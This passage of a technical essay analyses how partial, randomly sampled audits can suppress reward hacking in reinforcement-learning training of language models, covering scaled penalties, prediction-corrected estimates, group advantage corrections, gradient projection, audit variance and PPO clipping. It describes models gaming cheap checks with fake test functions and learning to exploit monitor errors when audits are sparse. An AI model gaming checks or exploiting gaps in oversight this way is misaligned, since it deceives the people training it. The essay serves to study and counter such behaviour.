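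The size of the hack mass was also a poor guide to which method would work best. Li and colleagues tried a more elaborate rule that could audit part of a group, and it made the hack mass more negative than low-pass audits did. But in a LeetCode run from a later checkpoint, the rule left hacking at 48%, compared with 31% for low-pass audits. Hack mass only adds up advantages, while the change in the model also depends on the gradients of all the responses and on the optimizer.

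### Late starts, unreliable audits and small budgets

The 31% in that comparison is also a reason for caution about low-pass audits. It came from a run that started from step 120 of unaudited training with a budget of 20% of the passes. With the same budget but a start from step 80, hacking fell to below 0.3% in both seeds. A single run isn't enough to establish that the later start caused the difference, but there is good reason to expect that it did.

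Once a model cheats on most prompts, most responses pass, so the number of passes no longer separates hard problems from easy ones. In the LeetCode runs that used the failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the eight groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than eight random ones. If all 16 responses to a prompt are hacks, their advantages are zero, so training does not discourage them. A trainer that audits the groups with the fewest passes first would reach such a group last.

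Li and colleagues did not test audits from the beginning of training, when hacks are rare. Low-pass audits might work well then, because an early hack on a hard problem would have few passing siblings and so would be more likely to be audited than a randomly chosen response. Their runs also lasted only 40 steps, and nobody knows whether hacking would return later or whether larger models would behave the same way.

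Both environments have a reliable audit that is easy to run, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work where audits are scarce. The three main LeetCode runs averaged about 34 audits per step, which would take an expert most of a working week at an hour per audit. Experts and AI monitors also make mistakes, and Wong and colleagues found that models can learn to exploit the systematic errors of even very accurate monitors.

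Smaller budgets are the most serious problem. When Li and colleagues reduced the LeetCode budget to 10% of the passes, low-pass audits left hacking at 40% and 45% in two seeds. A much heavier penalty at that budget suppressed hacking only temporarily. Wong and colleagues likewise found that light, infrequent penalties did not stop hacking.

The three groups in the table show why a small budget fails. Auditing a group of hacks with the reflected penalty only reverses the sign of that group's hack mass, so the total becomes negative only if the audited groups held more than half of it. Ten percent of 18 passes is 1.8 audits, slightly too few to check the smallest group every time, and the average total stays at +0.29.

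In the running example, the trainer can audit only 2% of the passing responses, which is two or three per batch if half of the 256 responses pass. Even if every audit caught a hack, a reward of −1 for each would do little to offset the rewards of 1 kept by the ten or so other hacks.

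## The case for correcting the estimate instead of raising the penalty

A third approach, besides the scaled penalty and the moderate one, is to estimate more carefully what a full audit would have done to the batch. An enormous penalty on one response is a crude estimate of that effect. The trainer can instead multiply a smaller quantity by 1/p, limit the factor, or apply it at a later step, where fewer operations remain to distort it.

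### Predicting the verdict

Suppose a predictor that takes little compute, such as a second language model, estimates the probability m that each passing response is a hack. If the trainer subtracted F × m from the reward and audited nothing, the predictor's errors would directly affect the reward, and the model could learn hacks that the predictor misses.

Random audits can correct those errors. As before, h is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, and Z is 1 if the trainer audits the response. The trainer estimates h as

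ĥ = m + (Z/p)(h − m)

and gives the response a reward of R − Fĥ. Without an audit, the estimate is just the prediction. With one, the trainer adds the prediction error, enlarged to stand for the errors on responses that nobody audited.

Since Z/p has an average of 1,

E[ĥ] = m + (h − m) = h,

however bad the prediction is. Only Z/p is random, and its variance is (1 − p)/p, so

Var(ĥ) = ((1 − p)/p) (h − m)².

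The variance is therefore proportional to the squared prediction error. The scaled penalty is the special case m = 0, which amounts to predicting that nothing is a hack.

The table applies this to the running example, with F = 2 and p = 2%. The good predictor gives hacks a probability of 0.9 and honest solutions 0.05, while the bad one gives every response 0.5.

| Response | Predictor | Reward without an audit | Reward with an audit | Average | Variance |
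|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | None | 1 | −99 | −1 | 196 |
| Hack | Good | −0.8 | −10.8 | −1 | 1.96 |
| Hack | Bad | 0 | −50 | −1 | 49 |
| Honest pass | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest pass | Good | 0.9 | 5.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Honest pass | Bad | 0 | 50 | 1 | 49 |

If 128 responses pass and 13 of them are hacks, the variances add up to 2,548 without a predictor, about 82 with the good one and 6,272 with the bad one. The bad predictor raises the total because it adds noise to every honest solution, which the scaled penalty would not do, and honest solutions outnumber hacks.

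A good predictor also penalizes hacks sooner. An unaudited hack gets −0.8, less than an honest failure gets, so the update discourages hacking even in a batch with no audits.

Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust, because its average is right if either the audit probabilities or the predictions are right. If half the audits crash, the average scaled penalty falls by half, but with the good predictor a hack still loses 1.9 on average, because the crashes halve only the correction for the predictor's remaining error of 0.1.

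The trainer has to fix the prediction before drawing the audit sample. It can fit the predictor to verdicts from earlier batches, but if it also uses the current verdicts, the measured errors on audited responses will be too small and the correction will partly vanish. The predictor also needs past audits or outside knowledge, because the label-swapping argument of Moya and colleagues rules out any guarantee for a predictor built from the cheap check's records alone.

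If the model discovers a hack that the predictor rates at 0, that hack keeps its reward of 1 until an audit finds it and applies the full penalty of 100. The average is still correct, but the variance returns to 196. Training may well push the model toward hacks the predictor misses, so a predictor that looks good at the start could become much less useful unless the trainer keeps updating it.

### Audits where the predictor is unsure

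*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of estimate to choose between customer-service systems. A language model scores every transcript, human experts review some of them, and the weighted difference between the reviews and the model's scores corrects those scores. The program sends more reviews to the cases where the model's scores are least reliable. In simulations, this cut the total cost by about half compared with uniform reviews.

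The variance formula gives a similar rule for audits during training. If the predictor's probabilities are accurate and all responses have gradients of similar size, the best audit probability is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is highest at m = 0.5. A response with m = 0.95 needs auditing less than half as often as one with m = 0.5, because the predictor has already imposed most of the penalty. Without a predictor, the best audit probability would be proportional to √m, so the most suspicious responses would get the most audits.

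The rule would almost never audit an unfamiliar hack with a predicted probability near zero. Setting a minimum audit probability limits this problem. The problem is less serious for Ao and colleagues because, unlike a model in training, the systems they compare don't learn from the reviews.

### Trading some bias for less variance

Unbiased corrections leave some variance that more predictions cannot remove. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies training with a few human labels and many labels from a teacher model. It starts from earlier "prediction-powered" methods, which use the human labels to correct the teacher's bias. With n human labels, the variance of these methods' gradient estimates cannot fall below S/n, however many examples the teacher labels. S is the part of the human-label gradient's variance that the teacher's gradient on the same examples doesn't account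 for.

Their remedy is to accept some of the teacher's bias. In the notation of audits, and leaving out a second weight that affects only the variance, the estimate becomes

ĥ = m + a (Z/p)(h − m),

with a between 0 and 1. At a = 1 it is unbiased, and at a = 0 the trainer ignores the audits. A lower a multiplies the variance by a² but leaves a fraction 1 − a of the prediction error uncorrected.

If B is the size of the teacher's bias in the gradient, and teacher labels are unlimited, Frankel and colleagues show that the best choice is

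a = B² / (B² + S/n),

which gives an average squared error of a × S/n. Take B² = 1 and S/n = 4. Then a is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.8, compared with 4 for the best unbiased estimate and 1 for trusting the teacher completely. Nobody knows B and S in advance, so their program adjusts the weights during training. They report better results than earlier methods of this kind in several types of language-model training, including GRPO.

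This is a good trade for a teacher whose mistakes don't change during training, but I would not use it unchanged for hacking. At a = 0.2, a hack that the predictor rates at 0 loses only 0.4 on average, less than the 1 it gains over a failure. The formula minimizes the error on the current batch, but training shifts the model toward whichever errors increase its reward. In the running example, a would have to stay above 0.5 for every hack to get less reward than a failure on average.

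### Capped weights and counted audits

A simpler way to reduce the variance is to cap the weight 1/p. If every response has the same audit probability, this has the same effect as lowering F. With a cap of 10 in the running example, a caught hack loses 20 instead of 100. The average penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 14 to 2.8. Both shrink by a factor of five, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve.

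A cap makes more sense when audit probabilities differ. In the crude scanner example, 10% of flagged responses and 1% of the others are audited, so the weights are 10 and 100. The table shows what happens to a hack that the scanner misses.

| Cap on the weight | Penalty when caught | Average penalty | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2 | 396 |
| 60 | 120 | 1.2 | 143 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |

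A cap of 60 removes almost two-thirds of the variance, and the average penalty still exceeds the gain of 1. At a cap of 25, a hack that evades the scanner yields a net gain on average, while a flagged one still loses 2 on average. The bias from capping always falls on the responses least likely to be audited, so the cap should stay above G/(pF) for the lowest audit probability in use, which is 50 in this case.

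The trainer can also divide by the number of audits it made, which statisticians call self-normalizing. With 128 passes and an audit probability of 2%, the expected number of audits is 2.56. If the trainer makes five, each caught hack counts as 128/5 = 25.6 responses instead of 50.

When audit probabilities are equal, this estimate of the total penalty is correct on average across batches with at least one audit. About 7.5% of batches would have no audits. If the trainer imposes no penalty in those batches, the average penalty falls from 2 to 1.85. Unequal audit probabilities add a further bias, which shrinks as the number of audits grows.

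The benefit depends on how common hacks are. With many audits, self-normalizing works much like predicting the batch's own hack rate for every response, and the fraction of the variance it removes is about equal to the fraction of passes that are hacks. That reduction is worthwhile if half the passes are hacks. In the running example only a tenth are, and with so few audits, self-normalizing makes the variance of the total penalty about 7% higher than with the fixed weight. A single audit that catches a hack would carry a penalty of 256.

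### Correcting a group's advantages

Any correction to the reward still has to survive normalization, and dividing by a standard deviation that includes a huge penalty cancels most of that penalty. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoid this in a blog post of 23 October 2026, *Audit the group, not the patch*, by correcting the advantages instead. By Li and colleagues' account, the trainer selects each group with probability q and audits all of its passes. It then calculates the group's normalized advantages twice, from the cheap check's rewards (A_weak) and from the rewards after the audit (A_full), and uses

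Â = A_weak + (Z/q)(A_full − A_weak),

where Z is 1 for a selected group and 0 otherwise.

Once the responses have been generated, A_weak and A_full are fixed, so the average of Â is A_full. This holds even if normalization is nonlinear, because the trainer normalizes before applying the random factor. The variance of Â is ((1 − q)/q)(A_full − A_weak)², which has the same form as the variance of a corrected prediction, with the weak check's advantage as the prediction.

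In the group with one hack, seven honest solutions and eight failures, the hack's normalized advantage is +0.97 without an audit and −2.22 after a full one. At q = 2%, the trainer uses +0.97 if the group is not selected for audit and −158.5 if it is. Weighted by the probability of selection, these values average −2.22, the same as under a full audit.

The correction doesn't remove the rare, enormous push. It only moves it past normalization, and gradient clipping and the optimizer still come afterward. If the trainer uses centered advantages, the correction is no better than a scaled penalty with whole-group audits, since both give the caught hack −93.25. A second normalization would also undo the benefit, so Li and colleagues switched off the one built into their training program.

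The method suppressed hacking in the experiments, though with some loss of accuracy in Countdown-Code. In LeetCode, with a third of the groups audited, hacks made up 0.12%, 3.44% and 0.16% of responses in the last ten steps of the three runs. At a budget of 10%, where low-pass audits with the reflected penalty had failed, the group correction brought hacking down to 0.82% in a single run.

Li and colleagues also tried a hybrid at that budget. They kept the low-pass audits but multiplied the change in each audited group's advantages by 3.1. They calculated this factor from sample responses so that the total reduction in hack mass would match a full audit's. Hacking fell to 0.04%, again in a single run. The hybrid is biased, since most groups still have no chance of an audit in a given batch, but the result suggests that small budgets failed because the correction was too weak, not because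 the audits were on the wrong groups.

### Removing the overlap with the reward

The simplest form of the gradient correction by Moya and colleagues is equivalent to a scaled penalty. Their main method, projected audit correction, first removes part of the estimated gradient of the hack probability.

The reason is that hacks pass the cheap check, so a step that makes hacks less likely tends to make passing less likely too, and it can take correct responses down with it. Write g for the gradient of the probability of passing and h for the gradient of the probability of a hack. The projected direction is

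v = h − ((g · h)/(g · g)) g,

which is what remains of h after removing everything that points along g. A small step against v lowers the probability of a hack without changing the probability of passing. If the cheap check accepts every correct response, then every pass is either correct or a hack, so whatever probability the hacks lose must go to correct responses.

An example with two weights shows the downside of doing this. Let g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), so v = (0, 0.8). The table shows how fast each probability changes when the trainer follows g and subtracts one unit of h or v.

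| Update | Passing | Hacks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient alone | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Minus the hack gradient | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Minus the projected gradient | +1 | −0.04 | +1.04 |

The projected update is better for correct responses, but it does little to stop hacks from increasing. The projection discards the part of the correction that would cancel the reward's push toward hacking. As hacks make up more of the passing responses, h becomes more like g, so the projection removes more of it. If every passing response were a hack, the two gradients would be equal and the projected correction would be zero.

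### Two tests with opposite results

Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task favored their method. Each prompt to Qwen2-0.5B contained a hint with the wrong answer but the right last two digits, so the model could pass the simple check by copying the hint. Demonstrations had already taught the model to solve the task and to copy the hint. At the start, it gave correct answers 30.5% of the time and hacks 39.1% of the time.

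Training without audits for 20 rounds of 16 responses raised the pass rate to 99.4% while nearly eliminating correct answers. With the projected correction, over 95% of answers were correct even when the trainer audited only a quarter of the passes. These partial audits took 72 checks per run, compared with 293 for a full audit. These figures are averages over five seeds.

The model's final result was about one percentage point better without the projection, reaching 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with quarter audits. The projection did help early in training. After five rounds with full audits, the model answered 85.0% of a separate set of prompts correctly with the projection and 65.6% without it.

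The projection made a much larger difference in Li and colleagues' failed adaptation in Countdown-Code. Hacks made up 64.8% of responses in the last ten steps with the projection and 15.2% without it. Each figure comes from a single run.

The projection is the most likely cause of the poor result, since the same correction did much better without it. The cheap check's reward kept reinforcing hacks, and the projected correction could not directly oppose that. But the projection can't be the whole explanation, because Moya and colleagues used one too. They made every correction at least as long as the optimizer's own step, however little of the hack gradient was left after the projection, whereas Li and colleagues chose the size of the correction in advance, on a separate starting model.

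They also had to redefine the projection, because the original rule did not work when they trained all the weights of a larger model. Moya and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights. The new version measured the overlap between gradients after adjusting for the optimizer's scaling of each weight, and the original guarantees do not cover it. The tasks also differ, since a model that has seen demonstrations of correct digit replacement has an easy alternative to hacking. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so the failure in Countdown-Code is stronger evidence against the projection than against gradient corrections in general.

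### Known error rates

Some corrections need no audits during training, only the cheap check's error rates. Cai and colleagues (2025) and El Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, both work on noisy rewards of this kind. In the simplest version, the check accepts a fraction α of wrong answers and rejects a fraction β of right ones, and the trainer replaces the reward R with

(R − α)/(1 − α − β).

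If the errors are random, this averages 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A fake run_tests() passes every time, so a hack is a systematic error rather than a random one. With α = 0.1 and β = 0, the corrected reward is still 1 for both an honest solution and a hack, and −0.11 for a failure. The formula only shifts and scales the rewards, so all centered advantages grow by a factor of 1.11, and standard-deviation normalization cancels that factor.

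## How much variance the scaling adds and what it costs

A scaled penalty matches the target penalty on average but never in an individual case. In the running example, a hack should lose 2 but loses either 0 or 100. This spread adds noise to the training signal, and the amount of noise depends only on the target penalty F and the audit probability p.

### The variance of one penalty

Write X for the penalty on a hack. It equals F/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

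E[X] = p × (F/p) = F,

E[X²] = p × (F/p)² = F²/p,

Var(X) = F²/p − F² = F² (1 − p)/p.

With F = 2 and p = 2%, the variance is 4 × 49 = 196, so the standard deviation is 14, around a mean of 2. The average square of the penalty, F²/p, doubles when the audit probability halves.

| Audit probability | Penalty for a caught hack | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 28% | 7.1 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
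| 10% | 20 | 36 | 6 |
| 2% | 100 | 196 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 3,996 | 63 |

The penalty's standard deviation divided by its mean is √((1 − p)/p), which is 7 at an audit probability p of 2%, whatever the value of F. A smaller F lowers the variance but weakens the training pressure against hacking. In one Countdown-Code run, Li and colleagues lowered F from 2 to 1, so that a hack received the same average reward as a failure. The variance fell to a quarter of its previous value, but hacks still made up 14.7% of responses in the last ten steps, compared with 0.8% for F = 2 with the same seed.

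### From the penalty to the gradient

The policy gradient multiplies each reward by s = ∇log π(y), so noise in the penalty becomes noise in the gradient. Even under a full audit, the gradient estimate has some variance, because different responses push the weights in different directions. The random audits add

F² ((1 − p)/p) × E[h |s|²]

per response, where h is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, and |s| is the length of s.

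To compare the two amounts, suppose that 45% of responses are honest solutions, 5% are hacks that pass and 50% are failures. Under a full audit their rewards are 1, −1 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.34. Suppose also that the baseline is the mean reward and that all responses have gradients of similar size, with an average |s|² of S. The full audit then has a variance of about 0.34 S per response. Random audits at 2% add 196 × 0.05 × S = 9.8 S, which brings the total to about thirty times the variance under a full audit.

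A thirtyfold increase in variance can mean up to thirty times as much training. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (Papini, Manganini and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on the number of samples a policy-gradient method needs to get close to a point where the gradient is zero. When the variance of the gradient estimate is the main obstacle, the bound grows in proportion to it. This is a worst case, so training may need fewer samples in practice.

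GRPO also spreads the noise to unpenalized responses, because catching one hack in a group of 16 raises every other response's advantage by 6.25. If another response in the group also uses a fake test function but isn't audited, its advantage rises from +0.5 to +6.75, and the update strongly reinforces the hack.

Li and colleagues measured this kind of noise for the much smaller reflected penalty. They took batches in which the trainer had audited only some of the passes in a group, shuffled the advantages among each group's hacks, and calculated how the update would affect the probability of hacking. In one set of eight batches, the effect varied by 2.2 times its average size, and in another by 0.85 times. Whole-group audits have no such variation, because every hack in the group gets the same penalty. With a scaled penalty, however, whole-group audits cluster the catches, so if four hacks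 share a group, the trainer catches all four or none.

### What a single batch contains

In the running example, the chance that a given response is a hack and the trainer audits it is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The chance that a batch of 256 contains no such response is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. About 20% of batches contain one and 3% contain more.

In roughly three batches out of four, the update reinforces about 13 hacks and penalizes none. In nearly all the others, a single response receives a penalty of 100. The total penalty per batch is therefore 0, 100 or occasionally 200, with a mean of 25.6 and a standard deviation of about 51.

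When hacks are rare, the ratio of the total penalty's standard deviation to its mean is about one over the square root of the expected number of catches. With 0.256 expected catches per batch, this ratio is about 2. A full audit catches 12.8 hacks per batch on average, which lowers the ratio to about 0.27.

The catches also come irregularly. The trainer averages one catch every four or five batches, but there is an 8% chance that the next ten batches will have none.

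### Larger batches, smaller steps and momentum

The usual ways to reduce noise all average the gradient over more responses. A batch of about 3,000 responses, nearly twelve times the size of the one in the example, would have a 95% chance of containing at least one catch. A batch of 12,800 would contain 12.8 catches on average, as many as a full audit of 256 responses. But each update would then require fifty times as much text, so the text for 200 ordinary updates would be enough for only four.

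Smaller steps have much the same effect. If each step has size α and the gradient estimate has variance V, then T steps move the weights an average distance proportional to αT and accumulate a variance of about α²TV. Dividing α by fifty and multiplying T by fifty leaves the distance unchanged and divides the variance by fifty. This again requires fifty times as many responses. If the trainer makes the steps smaller without taking more of them, the model also learns less about solving the problems.

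Momentum replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones and requires no extra responses. With the common coefficient of 0.9, a penalty of 100 enters the first update as 10, the next as 9 and the one after that as 8.1, so no single step is as large. But the contributions still add up to 100, so over a long run noise moves the policy's weights about as far as it would without momentum. A longer average would smooth the updates more, but it would apply much of the penalty after the policy had changed.

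### The comparison at an equal number of audits

The comparison so far has unfairly favored the full audit, which uses fifty times as many audits per batch. With 128 audits, a trainer can check every pass in one batch or 2% of the passes in each of fifty batches. The expected number of catches is 12.8 either way. If the policy stays fixed, the standard deviation of the estimated average penalty is 27% of its mean for the full audit and 28% for the partial one, so scaling adds almost no noise for a given number of audits.

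The partial audit even gives a lower-variance gradient estimate, because fifty batches contain fifty times as many rewards from the lighter check. Under the earlier assumptions, the variance of the whole estimate is 0.34 S/256 = 0.0013 S for the single batch and 10.14 S/12,800 = 0.0008 S for the fifty batches.

The best audit probability therefore depends on the price of an audit compared with that of a response. If a response costs g and an audit costs c, each response costs g + 0.5cp on average, since half of them pass. The variance per response is (0.14 + 0.2/p) S. The cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to the product of the two, which is smallest at

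p = √(2.9 g/c).

| Cost of an audit, in responses | Best audit probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 7,000 | 2% |

If an audit costs less than about three responses, the trainer should audit every pass. An audit probability of 2% makes sense when each audit takes something like an hour of an expert's time, but it would be a poor choice when the audit is a test suite that runs in a few seconds.

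This calculation assumes that the policy stays the same while the trainer collects fifty batches. During training, the policy changes after every batch, so the noise can have effects beyond slowing training down.

### Earlier work on rare events

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same difficulty with accidents and equipment failures. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies how to estimate a fixed policy's long-run reward when a rare event strongly affects that reward. In one test, the event had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000, so it contributed about 10 on average. A caught hack in the running example has the same probability, and the reward grows as the probability shrinks, as the scaled penalty does.

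The standard learning method received 2,300 steps for every step its rivals received, which gave it a 90% chance of encountering the rare event at least once, but its estimates were still worse. The proposed method made the event more frequent in a simulator and reduced its weight to compensate. In a second test, on a telecommunications network, links failed on about 0.9% of days, and the method raised that rate to 15.5% in simulation.

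*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) applied the idea to policy gradients. It used a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, but in 1% of attempts the landscape shifted and all penalties were a thousand times larger. An ordinary policy gradient learned to handle the normal attempts but barely reduced the average penalty, nearly all of which came from the rare attempts. The OFFER method learned to simulate the rare conditions in about 80% of attempts and did much better, averaged over 48 runs.

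The ordinary policy gradient in that test was unbiased, but that was not enough. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) found a similar weakness in PPO when the rare events were opportunities for reward. PPO did worse as these opportunities became rarer, while an evolutionary method that searches over whole policies was unaffected.

The remedy carries over only partly to audits. In a simulator, importance weighting reduces variance because the rare event is simulated more often than it would really occur and gets a weight below one. In an audit program, hacks are caught less often than they occur, and each one caught gets a weight of 50. More frequent audits would cost more, but the trainer could make hacks more common among the audited responses, either by auditing suspicious responses more often or by sampling from a version of the model that hacks more and reducing the weight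 of its responses. Papini and colleagues show that variance is lowest when each response is sampled in proportion to its ordinary probability times the length of its gradient estimate. With a scaled penalty, that would heavily favor sampling hacks.

### How noise changes where training ends

Ciosek and Whiteson also prove that their method converges as long as the simulator sometimes produces the rare event. A poorly chosen frequency only slows convergence. The proof assumes that training stays near a single optimum and that the steps shrink on a suitable schedule. Li and colleagues trained for 40 steps at a constant learning rate, and their model's behavior changed completely along the way, so the proof doesn't establish that noise from audits would only slow training.

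A toy model shows how noise can change the result even when the average gradient is right. Suppose all the hacks come from one habit, and each batch changes the log of the hack rate by a step size times the sum of the hacks' advantages. A batch has 12.8 hacks on average, each in a group with seven honest solutions and eight failures. An uncaught hack then has an advantage of +0.5, a caught hack has −93.25, and a hack under a full audit has −1.375. The table shows how the hack rate changes after one batch.

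| Step size | No catch | One catch | Average over all outcomes | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.6% | −8% | −1.6% | −1.7% |
| 0.01 | +7% | −58% | −9% | −16% |
| 0.05 | +38% | −99% | +7% | −59% |

Partial and full audits have nearly the same effect with the smallest step size. With the largest, partial audits increase the average hack rate, although the average gradient is the same as under a full audit. This happens because a hack rate cannot fall by more than 100%. Most of a very large penalty is wasted once hacking is close to zero, while the batches without a catch keep pushing the rate up. Smaller steps therefore help more than the variance calculation alone suggests.

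The policy also changes between catches. At an audit probability of 2%, an average of 49 hacks go undetected before each catch, and there is a 13% chance that the next hundred all go undetected. Each undetected hack earns the full reward. If a few dozen rewarded examples are enough to teach the model a hack, hacking will be common before the first penalty.

| Share of responses that are hacks | Batches without a catch |
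|---|---|
| 0.09% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 8% |

The trainer catches more hacks as hacking spreads, so the process partly corrects itself. Hacking might therefore rise to a quarter of responses before the trainer suppresses it, whereas a full audit would have stopped it at the start. The trainer also catches fewer hacks as hacking becomes rare, which makes the last few hard to remove. It also matters whether the hacks are alike. If the 5% consisted of ten unrelated kinds, the trainer would catch each kind about once in 39 batches, or five times in a run of 200 batches.

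### Accuracy in Countdown-Code

Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs are the best test so far of how much this noise harms training, but they are a mild one. The runs started from a model that hacked in a quarter of its responses. The trainer audited 28% of the passes, so the variance of a hack's penalty was about 10 instead of 196, and the first batch contained about 18 catches. The scaled penalty used centered advantages, which keep it unbiased.

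Scaling suppressed hacking in all three seeds, but the final models were worse at the task than the models trained with low-pass audits. The table shows the gap on 1,000 test problems with eight answers each.

| Seed | Lead over scaled penalty | Lead over group correction | Lead over full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 8.0 points | −2.1 points |
| 2 | 11.8 points | 11.5 points | 0.0 points |
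| 3 | 7.3 points | 10.0 points | +2.2 points |

The average lead over the scaled penalty was 8.4 points (p = 0.040 in a test across the three seeds), and in the last ten steps of training it was 7.8 points (p = 0.055). The group correction adjusts normalized advantages instead of rewards. Li and colleagues give no p-value for it, but the same test on its three differences gives about 0.01. Three seeds are very few for a test of this kind, so the more persuasive evidence is that both corrections were behind in every seed.

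Normalization could also explain the scaled penalty's result, since the low-pass runs used it and the scaled-penalty runs did not. But Li and colleagues also ran low-pass audits with centered advantages instead, and these models did even better than the normalized ones. In the two seeds with test results, they were 14.0 and 9.4 points ahead of the scaled penalty, so the lack of normalization doesn't explain the gap.

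Some models also wrote too much. With the scaled penalty, between 3.3% and 13.9% of test answers hit the 2,048-token limit, compared with at most 1.6% for low-pass audits. But low-pass audits were still 4.5 to 5.9 points ahead among the answers that could be read. When Li and colleagues let the models continue the cut-off answers to 4,096 tokens, only 9 of 1,779 were correct.

In LeetCode, the group correction and low-pass audits had similar accuracy in all three seeds. This is only weak evidence that the noise is harmless there, because accuracy hardly changed even when hacking was widespread.

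### What the two controls isolate

An unbiased correction could lose accuracy because its target is bad or because its estimate of the target is noisy. The full audit distinguishes the two because it applies the target update without any random draw. Its accuracy stayed within about two points of that of low-pass audits in each of the three seeds, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. The target is therefore not the problem, at least for the group correction, whose average update on a fixed batch equals the full audit's. The full audit matches the scaled penalty less closely, because Li and colleagues report no full audit with centered advantages.

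The other control kept the group correction but made the trainer more likely to audit groups with fewer passes, with a minimum audit probability of 10%. It divided each correction by its group's audit probability, so the average update on a fixed batch stayed the same and only the noise changed. With a similar number of audits, accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of the accuracy with low-pass audits.

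Together, the two controls are good evidence that noise caused the loss. However, the reallocation result comes from a single run with an unusual seed. In that seed, 23% of the group correction's answers were unreadable, almost all because they hit the length limit, and reallocating the audits removed nearly all of these. In the other two seeds, few answers were unreadable, and the model instead gave more wrong answers. Nobody has tested whether reallocation would help in those seeds.

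Choosing the probabilities also took extra audits. Li and colleagues set them using a sample of 1,000 groups in which they had checked all 5,250 passes, more than three times the 1,498 audits in the training run. They have not identified which part of the noise is harmful. One candidate is the group mean. In a Countdown-Code group of eight, catching one hack with a scaled penalty of 7.1 lowers the mean and so raises the advantage of every other response by 0.9, almost the full difference in reward between a correct answer and a failure.

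## Whether PPO's ratio clipping blunts a rare penalty

Like noise from the audits, PPO's ratio clipping can make a scaled penalty less effective than a full audit. Once a token's probability has moved far enough, clipping stops the penalty from changing it further, however large the penalty is. Clipping has no effect if the trainer makes only one update from each batch, but with many updates, a penalty of 100 may do little more than a penalty of 20.

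### The clipped objective

For a single token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability at sampling, A its advantage and ε the clip width. Schulman and colleagues maximize the average over all sampled tokens of

L = min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

The clip function returns r if r lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

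When the advantage A is positive, L equals A × min(r, 1.2), which rises with r up to 1.2 and is flat above that. When A is negative, multiplying by it turns the minimum into a maximum, so L equals A × max(r, 0.8), which is flat below 0.8. The gradient is zero where L is flat and A∇r = A r ∇log π everywhere else.

| Ratio r | Gradient if A is positive | Gradient if A is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | A r ∇log π | 0 |
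| 0.8 to 1.2 | A r ∇log π | A r ∇log π |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | A r ∇log π |

Clipping removes the effect of a change in the ratio only where that change would improve the objective. If a token's probability has moved in the opposite direction to the one its advantage favors, the token still contributes its full gradient, so a later update can reverse the change.

In the running example, every token of a caught hack has an advantage of −93.25, compared with −1.375 under a full audit. In both cases, the penalty stops pushing down a token's probability once its ratio falls below 0.8. The ratio reaches that limit in fewer updates with the larger penalty.

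### One update or many

At the first update after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so the gradient is A∇log π, the ordinary policy gradient, and clipping has no effect. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) make the same observation in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*. A trainer that makes one update per batch can therefore ignore ratio clipping when calculating the average effect of a penalty. But one pass through a batch can include several updates. If the trainer splits the batch into four parts and updates after each, the first update changes the ratios in the other three.

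The table gives the ratio over repeated updates for a caught hack in the group with seven honest solutions and eight failures. This toy calculation assumes that each update changes a token's log-probability by 0.001 × A × r until clipping stops it, and that nothing else affects the token.

| Penalty | Advantage | After 1 update | After 4 updates | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.375 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.973 |
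| 20 | −18.25 | 0.982 | 0.931 | 0.795 |
| 100 | −93.25 | 0.911 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| 1,000 | −937 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.392 |

After one update, the penalty of 100 lowers the log-probability about five times as much as the penalty of 20, but after twenty updates the ratios under the two penalties are almost the same.

With clipping, partial audits match a full audit over one update but not over twenty. At an audit probability of 2%, one update changes the hack's log-probability by −0.0014 on average over caught and uncaught hacks, the same as under a full audit. Over twenty updates, the average change is +0.005, so the hack becomes more likely, whereas a full audit would change the log-probability by −0.027. Without the clip, the average change under partial audits would be −0.012. The clip limits the rare decreases from caught hacks but not the small, frequent increases from uncaught ones, because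 an uncaught hack only reaches a ratio of 1.01.

The first update always applies the penalty in full, which limits how much clipping can weaken it. At worst, that update pushes the ratios of the hack's tokens below 0.8, and the later updates add no further penalty. With n updates per batch, the penalty then acts once while the reward for an uncaught hack acts n times, so the penalty's effective size is roughly 1/n of its nominal size. In the running example, two updates would cut the average penalty from 2 to 1, which only cancels the gain from hacking. Four updates, which is still an ordinary number for a language model, would cut it to 0.5.

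### How often catches are needed at the limit

Now suppose that the trainer makes so many updates that every batch takes the hack to the edge of the range. Its probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in a batch without a catch and falls by a factor of 0.8 in a batch with one. If f is the share of batches with a catch, hacking stays level in the long run when

0.8^f × 1.2^(1 − f) = 1,

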